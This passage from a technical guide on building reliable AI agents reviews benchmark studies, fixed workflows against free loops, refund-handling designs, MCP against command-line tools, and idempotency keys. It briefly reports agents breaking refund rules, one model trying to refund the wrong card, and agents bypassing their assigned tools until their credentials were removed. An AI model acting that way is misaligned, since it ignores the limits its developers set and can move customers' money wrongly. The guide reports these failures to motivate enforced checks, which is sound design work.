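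**Consistency.** GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 make a better comparison, since neither fails nearly everything. Accuracy on GAIA almost doubled, from 33.2% for GPT-5.2 to 62.8% for GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*. A score of 0.60 means that on roughly four in ten questions, or more, the agent was right on some runs and wrong on others.

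GPT-5.5 did better on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures seem to come from three. On 26 tasks, three runs make 78 attempts, and 62 successes give 79.5%. Five runs make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes gives that percentage. If so, the model had the same result every time on 21 tasks. It solved 18 or 19 tasks on all three attempts, for a pass^3 of about 70%, and 23 or 24 at least once, for a pass@3 of about 90%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 tasks every time in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

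These counts can also be used to check the assumption of independence. If GPT-5.5 had the same 79.5% chance of success on every task, about 13 of the 26 tasks would have had the same result all three times. The actual number was 21. Most of its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

Two measures of an agent's predictability are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Calibration scores have risen from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Newer models have not steadily improved on discrimination. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (0.72 against 0.57) but slightly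 lower on GAIA (0.76 against 0.80).

The predictability score can be misleading, as it is for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An agent that always claims certainty and succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.80 for both calibration and overall predictability. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 for calibration and 0.81 for predictability, with an accuracy of 80.0% and a discrimination of 0.54. Its high predictability score therefore mostly reflects its accuracy, and its confidence barely helps its owner choose which results to check. This undercuts the researchers' claim that their metrics are independent of raw accuracy. For the same reason, the 80% repair rate looks optimistic for an agent that has to find its own mistakes, although noticing one bad step may be easier than judging a finished task.

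**Robustness.** Tool faults barely affected most models. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for robustness, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.62. But the test was mild, because the fault injector retried each interrupted call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for only about 10% of interrupted calls, so agents had to handle a fault in only about 2% of all calls.

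Rewording caused more trouble. Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive model lost a third of its accuracy when the questions looked like casual typing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91. Rewording does less harm on τ-bench because only a few sequences of actions make sense there, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search.

However, some of the rewordings are not equivalent to the originals. In one sample question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them.

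On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. The most common violation across the models was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.60, slightly above the 0.5 that counts as "medium", but that average seems to be based on only five runs.

With such uneven profiles, a single reliability score isn't much use for choosing a model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 0.84 overall, yet Gemini is more consistent and GPT-5.5 handles rewording better. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same measures but keeps them separate, and the organization sets a minimum for each before testing. This seems the better approach for a small team too, since an agent that issues refunds and one that drafts blog posts need different minimums.

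The published version of the study corrects several earlier errors. The preprint's consistency figures are too low because an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The team later discovered that its GAIA harness had let agents find the answers in a file on the test machine and on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software library had also made the agents fail every question with an Excel file. Results meant to measure a model can easily reflect problems in its harness instead.

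### Would a more capable model be enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how manageable their failures are. They accept that raising accuracy to 100% would also make an agent reliable, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But current models are far from that on realistic tasks, they say, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

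How useful it is to measure consistency separately depends on how high accuracy is. An agent with an average accuracy of 80% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 17%, if its failures are spread evenly over all tasks, to 80%, if it always fails on the same ones. At 99% accuracy, the range is only 92% to 99%. A separate measurement therefore adds less information as accuracy approaches 100%, which makes the objection stronger. The objection is still weak when it comes to harm, because an agent that fails once in a hundred tasks might misname a file or delete the whole folder. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the requests that a team's own users send.

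More consistency isn't always better, either. The researchers point out that someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time.

They acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. It covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and they have not yet tested complete products such as Claude Code or Codex. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The harm scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and the tests did not include deliberate attacks on the agents. The verified part of τ-bench is very small. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 scored 82.1%, 80.8% and 79.5% on it, and if each task was run three times, each model had only one more successful run than the next.

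*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), published in October, offers some evidence on models released since May 2026. It tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, with three attempts per task, and labels the tasks "go", "divert" or "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, so no task succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached only 0.111. The failures recurred across attempts, so rerunning these agents would have helped little.

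The company that hosts a model can also affect the results. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many providers, uses *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, to compare models and the providers that serve them on the same airline tasks, with the same simulated customers and grading. GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% on November 20, 2026. OpenRouter chose the benchmark to detect differences between providers rather than to rank models by capability, and it uses the same signals to decide where to send requests that involve tool calls. A small team that changes providers to save money may therefore need to repeat its reliability tests, even if the model's name stays the same.

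## Who decides the next step: fixed workflows and free loops

A developer who wants a more reliable agent can leave fewer decisions to the model. Most systems fall between two extremes, the fixed workflow and the free loop, in which the model chooses every step.

### Six patterns

Anthropic's 2024 guide named most of these patterns. The state machine is a much older idea from ordinary software.

| Pattern | What goes in | Who chooses the next step | How it typically fails |
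|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | The output of the previous call | The developer, in advance | An early mistake reaches every later call |
| Routing | The request and a list of categories | The model picks a branch that the developer wrote | The request lands in the wrong branch or fits none |
| Parallel calls | The same text for every call, or one piece each | The developer, in advance | The results conflict or don't fit together |
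| Generate, then check | A draft and the criteria for judging it | The checking model, up to a limit on rounds | The checker passes a bad draft or never stops objecting |
| State machine | The conversation, plus instructions and tools for the current stage | The model or the code, within the moves the developer allowed | The user wants something for which no move exists |
| Free loop | The goal, all the tools and the full history | The model | The agent skips a rule, repeats a failed action or stops early |

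A fixed chain is slow because each call waits for the previous one, but each call has an easier task. Code between the calls can also check the results. If one call extracts a refund amount larger than the order total, the code can stop the chain before later calls use the wrong amount.

Routing lets the developer write separate instructions for refunds and technical questions, so that improving one doesn't spoil the other. But a branch can't correct a routing mistake, so if the router is right 95% of the time and the branches 98%, the system handles about 93% of requests correctly.

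Parallel calls can split a job into parts or repeat the same job. Three reviewers that are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority in 97% of cases, but only if their mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely when all three use the same model. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends deciding how to combine the answers before building anything. It also warns that a checker may keep finding minor faults long after a draft has stopped improving, so the developer should cap the number of rounds.

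*Beyond IVR* (2026) tests a state machine for customer support that gives the model one stage of the procedure at a time. After each tool call, the code uses the result to choose the next stage, then replaces the prompt and the available tools. In a refund procedure, a model still verifying the customer's identity would have no refund tool to call. The study compares this design with a single long prompt that contains the whole procedure as if-then rules, with every tool available from the start.

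*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a looser version. A second model reads the conversation, tracks where each of the customer's requests stands in a workflow graph and gives the first model its next step. It can drop a request the customer has abandoned or merge two that turn out to be the same. A plain state machine needs extra code for that, but the second model can track requests incorrectly.

### A refund, handled two ways

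A dispute in *LedgerAgent* (2026) shows the difference between the two extremes. A customer returning a $989.70 order wants the refund on a Mastercard but paid with a gift card. The shop refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account.

In a fixed workflow, one model call would extract the order number and the requested payment method from the message. Ordinary code would then look up the order, check the return deadline and compare the Mastercard with the payment record. Since they don't match, the code would send a prepared reply offering the gift card. The model can't call the refund function, so the customer can't talk it into sending the money to the Mastercard.

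The customer may grumble but accept the gift card in a second message that contains no order number. Unless the developer planned for a reply and stored the details of the first request, the workflow treats this message as a new case and prompts the customer to identify the order.

A free loop handles the reply easily because the earlier messages are in its history. The system prompt contains the refund policy, and the model has tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and writing to the customer. It could also help someone who wants to return one item, exchange another and change the delivery address, in any order. But the policy is only text in a prompt, and the model may not follow it. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the Princeton reliability tests.

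In *LedgerAgent*, the model tried to refund the wrong card. Code intercepted the call, compared the card with the order's payment history, and returned a message listing the permitted methods. The model explained this to the customer, who agreed to have the refund go to the gift card. The model then resubmitted the return with that change.

This design combines a fairly free conversation with a fixed check on the one action that moves money. The check looks for the card in a list, so the result is the same however the customer phrases the demand. Such a check works only for rules that a developer can write as code, such as "refund to the original payment method." A rule like "refund if the damage was probably our fault" still needs the model's judgment or a person's.

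### 12-Factor Agents

The best-known argument for keeping agents small is *12 Factor Agents*, a guide that Dex Horthy of HumanLayer wrote in April 2025. According to AI Engineer, which hosted his talk on the guide that year, he drew on conversations with more than 100 founders, builders and engineers.

Most of the builders Dex spoke to had given up on the plain free loop. After 10 to 20 turns, the model lost track and kept trying the same broken approach. He recommends agents of 3 to 10 steps, perhaps 20 at most, inside a larger program of ordinary code.

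HumanLayer releases its own software this way. When a person approves a code change, ordinary code installs it on a test system and runs the tests. An agent then takes over, with a single instruction to deploy that version to production. In Dex's example, the agent proposes to deploy the frontend, the part that users see. The person rejects this and casually asks for the backend first. The model's main contribution is to turn that remark into a changed plan. The agent proposes the backend, gets approval, then proposes the frontend again. Afterwards, ordinary code tests the live system.

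Three of the twelve factors are about what the developer should control directly. Owning the prompts means writing the exact instructions and testing them like code, rather than leaving the wording to a framework. Owning the context means choosing how to present the history to the model, for instance by removing errors once the agent has resolved them.

Developers who control the agent's loop can handle each tool call differently. The program runs a request for a list of open issues at once and returns the result to the model. If the call is a question for the user, the program saves the history, leaves the loop and resumes when the answer arrives. It also waits for a person's approval before taking a risky action.

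For this to work, the program must be able to pause after the model chooses an action but before the action runs. Dex calls this his top feature request for every framework. Without it, he writes, a developer must either hold the task in memory and lose it if the program restarts, restrict the agent to harmless actions, or let the agent act and hope nothing goes wrong.

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) gives more formal reasons to distrust the free loop. A rule such as running tests after an edit exists only in the model's input, and no code enforces it. The loop itself doesn't limit how often the model retries a failed step. When the model changes its plan, the new plan replaces the old one, so a developer may be unable to tell later which plan led to which action. Wei proposes using a fixed graph for each version of the plan and trying small repairs before replanning,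 but has not tested this design. Many harnesses already have step limits and traces, which address part of the problem.

The guide gives no measurements to support its figure of 10 to 20 steps, and the figure is probably out of date for coding, where agents now handle much longer tasks. Dex expected agents to become more capable. He argued that small agents would still make sense as models improved, because a developer could hand over a larger part of the program each time and check that quality held up. He is not attached to particular techniques. Heavybit's *What's Missing to Make AI Agents Mainstream?* quotes him on his team's later method for coding agents, which separates research, planning and implementation. He tells people that the team may drop it within six months.

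### A state machine for an agent that issues refunds

In the summer of 2026, the developer Dragos Bilaniuc started building Kept, an open-source agent that can issue refunds and handle returns for online shops. He explains in *Reliability at the core* (2026) that he drew up a state machine before writing any of the loop's code.

His state machine covers the running of the loop and has no separate stages for a refund. Kept is always waiting either for the model or for its tools, and Bilaniuc listed everything that could happen while it waits. The model may finish, call a tool, refuse, hit its output limit, overflow the context window or stop for a reason the code doesn't recognize. The connection may fail, or a tool may return its result.

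He then made a table with these events as rows and the two states as columns. In each cell, he wrote what the program should do or, if the combination was impossible, why it was impossible and which part of the code prevented it. He defined an ending wherever the loop could not call the model again. The eight endings are a reply to the customer, a full conversation, and six kinds of failure, including an empty reply and too many steps.

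The state machine addresses some of the bugs found in larger products. For example, Gemini CLI treated an empty reply as a sign that the model had finished, whereas Kept has to report it as a failure. The state machine doesn't stop the model from refunding the wrong amount, and preventing that requires a check on the refund itself.

When a turn fails, Kept restores the conversation to what it was before the customer's latest message, so the model doesn't start its next attempt from a half-finished history. The discarded steps stay in the trace. But restoring the conversation can't reverse a refund that already went through, so the refund function also has to detect repeated requests.

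### What teams with working agents did in 2025

Pan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much freedom builders give their agents. Between April and November 2025, they collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about deployed systems, and interviewed 20 teams.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, including the insurance pipeline C01, the team had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Some of these pipelines had more than 20 subtasks. These systems fall between fixed workflows and free loops, since the model keeps some freedom within each stage. Only one team, C09, let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

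Of the 60 people who answered the survey question about steps, 68% said their agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it runs fewer than five. The interviewed teams set such limits because the tasks are difficult, the model plans unpredictably and longer runs cause delays. They used structured workflows to keep behavior predictable and to let experts check the work.

The teams also limited the damage that a wrong step could do. In case C16, an agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report for the engineers. Other teams tested an agent's changes in a sandbox before applying them to the real system. Customer-facing agents tended to have the most restrictive workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and human approval at critical points.

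Some teams put their rules in the prompt instead. About half of the deployed agents had system prompts under 500 tokens, but 12% had prompts over 10,000. Interviewees described prompts that grew as the team added exceptions and policies. A long prompt takes less work to write than a state machine, but the model may not follow it.

The sample has several weaknesses. The participants volunteered, and the researchers cite snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others, so teams that know one another may be overrepresented. Even if the 60 answers had been a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Some interviews were with very large companies, which have compliance rules and in-house experts that a lone developer doesn't have. About half of the deployed agents serve a company's own employees, so the results may apply less to products sold to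 the public.

A bigger problem is that the main results cover only agents that reached deployment. The study doesn't compare the failure rates of fixed and free designs, so it can't show that structure got these agents deployed. The popularity of structured workflows shows that experienced teams thought they were worth the effort with 2025 models.

### Frameworks and custom code

The same teams wrote their own harness in 17 of 20 cases and gave Pan and colleagues several reasons. Ready-made frameworks didn't fit well with the company data and systems their agents had to work with. One company (C14) needed a different setup for each client. The basic loop is also short enough to write from scratch, as C12 did, and this avoids a large library with many dependencies. Some companies prohibit certain outside libraries.

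Independent developers are rarely forbidden to use libraries, but it matters to them that the loop is short. Dependencies can also introduce bugs, as the library bugs collected by Islam and colleagues show. Anthropic adds that its customers often make mistakes because they misunderstand what a framework does internally.

Most of the deployed systems in the survey still used a framework. The most common were LangChain and LangGraph, with 25% of all systems, and CrewAI, with 11%. Without a framework, a developer has to write code to handle dropped connections and rate limits and to save progress, which takes longer than writing the loop itself.

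Martin (2025), who built an open-source research agent, uses LangGraph for checkpointing, which saves a run's progress so it can resume later, but builds only with its basic nodes and edges. He argues that ready-made agent components make it harder to remove structure when a better model makes it unnecessary. AI Engineer describes Dex's guide, which isn't anti-framework either, as a wish list for tools that save time but still expose the prompts, state and control flow.

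### The case for letting the model decide

Opponents of fixed workflows often cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. They argue that each fixed step in an agent contains an assumption about what the model can't do. A better model may make that assumption wrong, but the program will still follow it.

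Martin describes a workflow for web research that he released in late 2024. One model call divided the question into report sections, and several others researched and wrote the sections in parallel. He avoided tool calls because models made them unreliably at the time. Within months models had become better at calling tools, but his workflow couldn't take advantage of it. The sections also fitted together badly because separate calls had written them at the same time.

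Martin removed most of his old structure when he switched to agents that could plan their own research, but he still had each agent write its own section. He had overlooked that this was what made the reports disjointed, and they stayed that way until he moved all the writing to a single final step. The resulting system scored 43.5 on a benchmark for research agents, which put it in the top ten in July 2025.

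The argument may be stronger now that labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train models on tasks where they act and respond to the results. Raykar (2025) warns that a complex web of workflows and roles may work against what such a model has learned. Zunic goes further in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*. His company, Browser Use, makes agents that operate web browsers. It threw away an early version with thousands of lines of supporting code and replaced it with a plain loop.

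Zunic's main complaint is that developers give the model too few possible actions. An agent that can only click, type and scroll gets stuck when a page needs something else. The new version can send the browser almost any command, so when one approach fails, the model can often find another. He recommends starting with "maximal capability" and adding restrictions where tests show the agent needs them. One of his fixes adds a little structure by requiring the agent to call a `done` tool to finish an unattended run, which makes it less likely to stop too early.

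For some tasks, no developer could write the steps down in advance. A researcher may find in the fifth article that the original question was badly framed, or that one source cites ten better ones. In *Build Capabilities, Not Factories* (2026), a research scientist recounts spending months on a research pipeline with more than 10,000 lines of code. The scientist responded to each weakness by adding another stage or setting, but the results barely improved. Over a weekend in March 2026, the scientist replaced the pipeline with four command-line tools and about 500 lines of instructions for Claude Code. The instructions explain why a good researcher follows up citations but don't specify when to do it.

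The scientist judged the new reports to be at least as good, but there was no formal evaluation. The evidence for the other success stories has similar gaps. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (Qu, 2025) reports that the software company Vercel reduced an internal data agent to a single tool for running commands, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. But the test had only five queries, so the agent got one more right than before.

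These examples mostly involve research, coding and browsing, where a person can judge the result and a wasted step does little harm. None involves sending money to customers. The scientist still recommends fixed pipelines for small, cheap models and for jobs where speed matters more than quality.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) objects that using more computing power is often impractical. It points to Stockfish, the leading chess program, which combines search methods designed by people with a small neural network. Some jobs also have steps in a stable order, so there is no benefit in having a model work out the order again. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) uses fixed stages to assign customs codes to goods, because results vary less and developers can find faults and control costs more easily.

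The balance between fixed workflows and free loops can change even for the same kind of work. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Agentless, a system that fixed software bugs in three set stages (find the fault, repair it, check the repair) and did better than agents that planned their own steps. Newer coding agents such as pi let the model choose the sequence.

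*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that almost all harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models". That seems right for code that compensates for a model's weaknesses, like Martin's ban on tool calls, but wrong for the refund check. A better model may break the rule less often, but the shop still has to decide where refunds can go, and a few lines of code can enforce that decision every time.

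*Agent Harness Engineering* recommends adding a constraint only after a real failure and removing it only when a more capable model makes it redundant. To do this, a team has to record why it added each constraint and rerun the task that failed. Waiting for the first real failure would be a mistake for an agent that can issue refunds, since the developer can foresee the obvious failures.

### Have builders loosened control since 2025?

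Anthropic's advice has shifted toward giving the model more control. In 2024, it recommended multi-step agents only where simpler solutions fell short. By March 2026, it advised developers to try the whole job as a single agent first, with the steps written into the prompt, and to split it into a workflow only if that proved unreliable. Others still recommend the reverse, including *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026), which tells readers to start with workflows and move to agents only when a task needs them.

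Usage data shows some people giving coding agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell a little. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part.

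Those figures cover the users of one product and don't show how developers design their own agents. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls made through its API and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. Claude classified the calls from limited information, so the true share could be quite different.

Wei counted free loops in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects, while Pan and colleagues found only one unconstrained agent among the 20 teams they interviewed. This difference isn't evidence of a change over time, because open-source projects differ from business systems and the two studies define their categories differently. Wei also noticed that agents built as graphs often got stuck repeating failures, while those built as state machines rarely did.

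Many people without programming experience build workflows. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analyzed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool in which users connect boxes on a screen to automate a job. Only 23% were simple chains, and 19% contained cycles. Most often, ordinary logic came both before and after a model call.

Few of the templates handle bad answers from the model. About 30% contained error handling, but only 11% had any that Tang and colleagues could link to the model's output. Human approval steps were also uncommon. Users may add such checks when they adapt a template, and the files don't show what happens when the workflow runs. Still, a fixed workflow can pass a wrong amount to the accounts as easily as a free loop can.

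None of this work repeats the 2025 survey with the same questions, so the overall trend remains uncertain. In coding, at least, some developers now let the model choose the steps and set the conditions it runs under. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes this as writing a "loop specification", which sets out what starts the agent, what it should achieve, how it works, how to check the result and when to stop. For the invoice agent, a new email would start the run, and the goal would be a file in the right supplier's folder. The model could use any way of searching for the supplier, but code would confirm that the file was there and that the amount matched. If no supplier could be found, the run would end as "blocked", and the owner would know which invoice to look at.

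## Tools, connectors and actions that must not happen twice

An agent can act only through its tools, whether the developer sets the steps in advance or the model chooses them. The model usually sees a description of a tool rather than its code, and has to work out from that description when to call the tool and what to pass to it.

### What the model reads about a tool

A description has a name, an explanation of what the tool does, and a schema, which lists the arguments with their types and marks the ones the model must supply. Here is a poor description of a refund tool:

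```
name: refund
description: Processes refunds.
arguments:
  id            string, required
  amount        number, required
  reason        string, required
```

And here is a better one for the same function:

```
name: refund_order
description: Pays the customer back for one returned order.
  Call get_order first. Use only if the status is "returned".
  To swap an item, use exchange_item. A refund is final.
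arguments:
  order_id      string, required. From get_order, e.g. "A-1042".
                Not the customer number.
  amount_cents  integer, required. $49.50 is 4950.
  reason        required. One of: damaged, wrong_item,
                changed_mind, unknown
```

In the poor version, `id` could refer to the order, the customer or the payment. All three IDs are strings, so the harness's type check accepts any of them. The model could enter a refund of $49.50 as 49.5 or 4950, and one of these is wrong by a factor of 100. The schema also requires a reason, so if the customer gave none, the model will probably invent one. The better version lets the model choose "unknown" and specifies which tool to use when a customer wants to exchange shoes for a larger size.

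The function itself still has to check that the order came back and that the refund isn't more than the customer paid, because even the better text doesn't enforce either condition.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) analyzed 10,831 MCP servers and found that poor descriptions were widespread. In its tests, following a set of quality rules for descriptions raised the chance that a model picked a server over equivalent ones by up to 260%. Correctly explaining what the tool does mattered most for vague requests, and completeness became critical as requests grew more specific. The 260% figure concerns a choice between tools that do the same job, so it doesn't show how many tasks fail because of a bad description.

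Error messages are, in effect, also part of a tool's description. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP standard, recommends returning an error to the model when the model can act on it. Its example is a message that a departure date must be in the future, followed by the current date. The standard also warns that two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, in which case the harness should add a prefix to tell the tools apart.

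### Functions, servers and commands

The simplest way to add a tool is to write a function in the harness, as in the invoice agent. The developer controls both the code and the description. But someone has to write a function for each operation, and other harnesses can't use these functions.

An MCP server is a separate program, often run by another company, that provides tools. The harness requests a list of these tools, adds their descriptions to the model's input and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. GitHub's official server has 44 tools, and any harness that supports MCP can use them without custom code.

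To use command-line programs, the model needs only a tool that runs commands in a terminal. For example, it can run `gh pr create` to propose a code change on GitHub. Models learned to use popular programs in training. For an unfamiliar one, the developer can write a README file or a skill, which the model reads only when a task calls for it. Once loaded, a skill takes up context, and *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) warns that unnecessary content may also distract the agent.

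The main complaint about MCP is that its tool descriptions use too many tokens. Zechner counted 13,700 tokens for the 21 tools in Playwright's server, which controls a web browser, and 18,000 for the 26 tools in Chrome DevTools. At the Fable 5.2 price used earlier, sending 13,700 tokens with each of 50 requests costs $5.48 without caching and about 65 cents with it, even if the agent never opens a browser.

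A harness can avoid sending most of these tokens and still use MCP. Hermes, an open-source agent, gives the model one tool that lists and describes the server's tools and another that calls any of them by name. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 70,836 input tokens per completed task for Hermes with GitHub's server, compared with 216,986 for four harnesses that sent all 44 tool descriptions with every request. No other harness in the study fetched descriptions on demand, so other differences may also have contributed to Hermes's lower token use.

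### Which works better?

In *MCP vs CLI*, Zechner (2025) compared the two approaches using terminalcp, a program he built to let an agent operate other terminal programs, such as debuggers. He tested an MCP server and a command-line version of terminalcp, along with tmux and screen, two older programs for the same purpose. Claude Code attempted three tasks ten times with each of the four tools, for 120 runs in all.

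Both versions of terminalcp succeeded every time. The MCP runs took 51 minutes and cost $19.45, compared with 66 minutes and $19.95 for the command-line runs. Part of that gap arose because Claude Code had a smaller model check every terminal command for malicious content but skipped this check for MCP calls. On the hardest task, in which Claude had to operate another coding agent, every run with screen failed, even though models knew screen from training and had never seen terminalcp. Zechner concluded that the quality of a tool matters more than the protocol. However, his MCP server offered only one tool, so the test provides little evidence about servers with dozens.

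*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested larger MCP servers on 729 tasks in three business platforms, including one made by ServiceNow, where most of the researchers work. The MCP agents used popular open-source servers unmodified, while the terminal agents wrote code that called the platforms' APIs directly. Across four models, the MCP agents completed 33–39% of the tasks and the terminal agents completed 73–79%.

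The MCP agents failed mostly because they lacked the tools they needed. One agent, told to order an iPad, found it in the catalog but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. On ServiceNow, where they had 83 narrow tools, the MCP agents succeeded at most 18.5% of the time. They did best on the platform whose server had seven general tools for reading and changing any record. The researchers therefore attribute the failures to the choice of tools, not to MCP itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an attempt cost about the same with MCP ($0.51) as in the terminal ($0.56), but each success cost about twice as much with MCP ($1.55 compared with $0.77).

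The format alone can also matter, at least for weaker models. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) presented the same operations either as MCP tools or as commands, with the same code behind them. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on simulated household tasks. In a simulated web shop it did better with MCP, scoring 64.4 against 59.5 with commands. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which did best overall, the scores for the two formats never differed by more than four points.

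Shi and colleagues also found a way to recover from badly written calls. The model first chooses the operation and its arguments in a neutral form. If it then writes the actual call incorrectly, the harness has it correct the call without reconsidering the choice. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.8 to 9 points in all six settings they tried.

For costs, the August 2026 study by Alier Forment and colleagues is the most useful measurement, though it had hoped for a clearer answer. Its agents had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, propose the change and count some files. The researchers then checked the repository itself instead of trusting the agent's report. These are the median input tokens for completed runs:

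| Harness | Command line only | With GitHub's MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | not supported in the version tested |
| Tau | 16,459 | not supported |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 |

Each figure comes from two to four runs, and the mix of models differs between cells. In the 13 cases where the same harness and model finished the task both ways, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Token use typically varied by a factor of 1.5 between identical runs, so Alier Forment and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Each approach failed in 3 of 19 runs. The choice of harness made a far larger and more stable difference. Tau, an independent program built on pi's design, had a similar result, which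 suggests that the minimal design accounts for the savings.

Such tests easily go wrong. In an earlier trial by the same team, only six of the 21 runs with the MCP server connected used its tools exclusively. Many agents used the terminal instead. Telling them to use the assigned tools made little difference, but removing the credentials for the other route worked much better. Developers who need to keep an agent away from a tool should remove the agent's credentials for it.

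### When an MCP server is worth having

Many agents have no terminal, and a support agent that talks to strangers probably shouldn't have one. Without a terminal, an agent can only use tools through MCP or a function in the harness. Zechner also accepts MCP where no good command-line program exists.

MCP can limit what an agent may do. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a command-line program normally lets the agent do everything the program can, whereas an MCP server exposes only the operations its developer declared. The comparison favors the command line on setup, speed and cost, and MCP on security, governance and scale. An MCP server can also hold the password or access key itself, so the agent's terminal never contains it. This only helps if the server is trustworthy.

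The other advantage is wide adoption. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 950 servers in Claude's directory and 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. The downloads show that developers use the standard, but they don't measure how well it works. Administrators can now approve a server once for a whole company, which matters to a small team that sells to businesses. A lone developer connecting to three known services gains much less.

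Alier Forment and colleagues sensibly argue that a standard catalog is useful when the services an agent will encounter can't be known in advance. If the developer knows every operation beforehand, most of the catalog describes work the agent will never do.

The two approaches can be combined. The programmer Armin Ronacher had argued that code often works better than MCP, but in *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools* (2025) he acknowledged that command-line tools also have stubborn problems. He proposed an MCP server with a single tool that accepts code. For a new tool whose users already have a terminal, Zechner recommends writing a good command-line program first, because the agent can filter its output with other programs before reading it. Adding an MCP server on top is then easy.

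### One refund, paid twice

A refund tool's reply may fail to arrive, however the developer connects the tool. For example, a customer returns an order and the agent requests a refund of $49.50. The payment company pays, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent gets a timeout error, the same error it could get if no refund had been made, so it requests the refund again.

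An idempotency key prevents a second payment. The harness attaches this label to the request and reuses it on every retry, so that the payment company can recognize a repeat.

| Time | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests a $49.50 refund | The agent requests the refund, and the harness adds the key `refund-R77` |
| 10:00:02 | The company pays $49.50 | The company pays $49.50 and stores the result under `refund-R77` |
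| 10:00:30 | No reply arrives, and the tool reports a timeout | No reply arrives, and the tool reports a timeout |
| 10:00:35 | The agent requests the refund again | The agent requests the refund again, with the same key |
| 10:00:37 | The company pays another $49.50 | The company finds the key and returns the stored result |

The harness should create the key, because a model might write a new one for each attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. This method works for any tool, but it can miss a repeated request. If the time is rounded down to the hour, a request at 10:59:50 and a retry at 11:00:05 get different keys, and the customer gets two refunds. The same happens if the model rewords the reason for the refund. For refunds, it is safer to use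 business data such as the return number (R77 in the example), which stays the same however often the agent retries or rewords the request.

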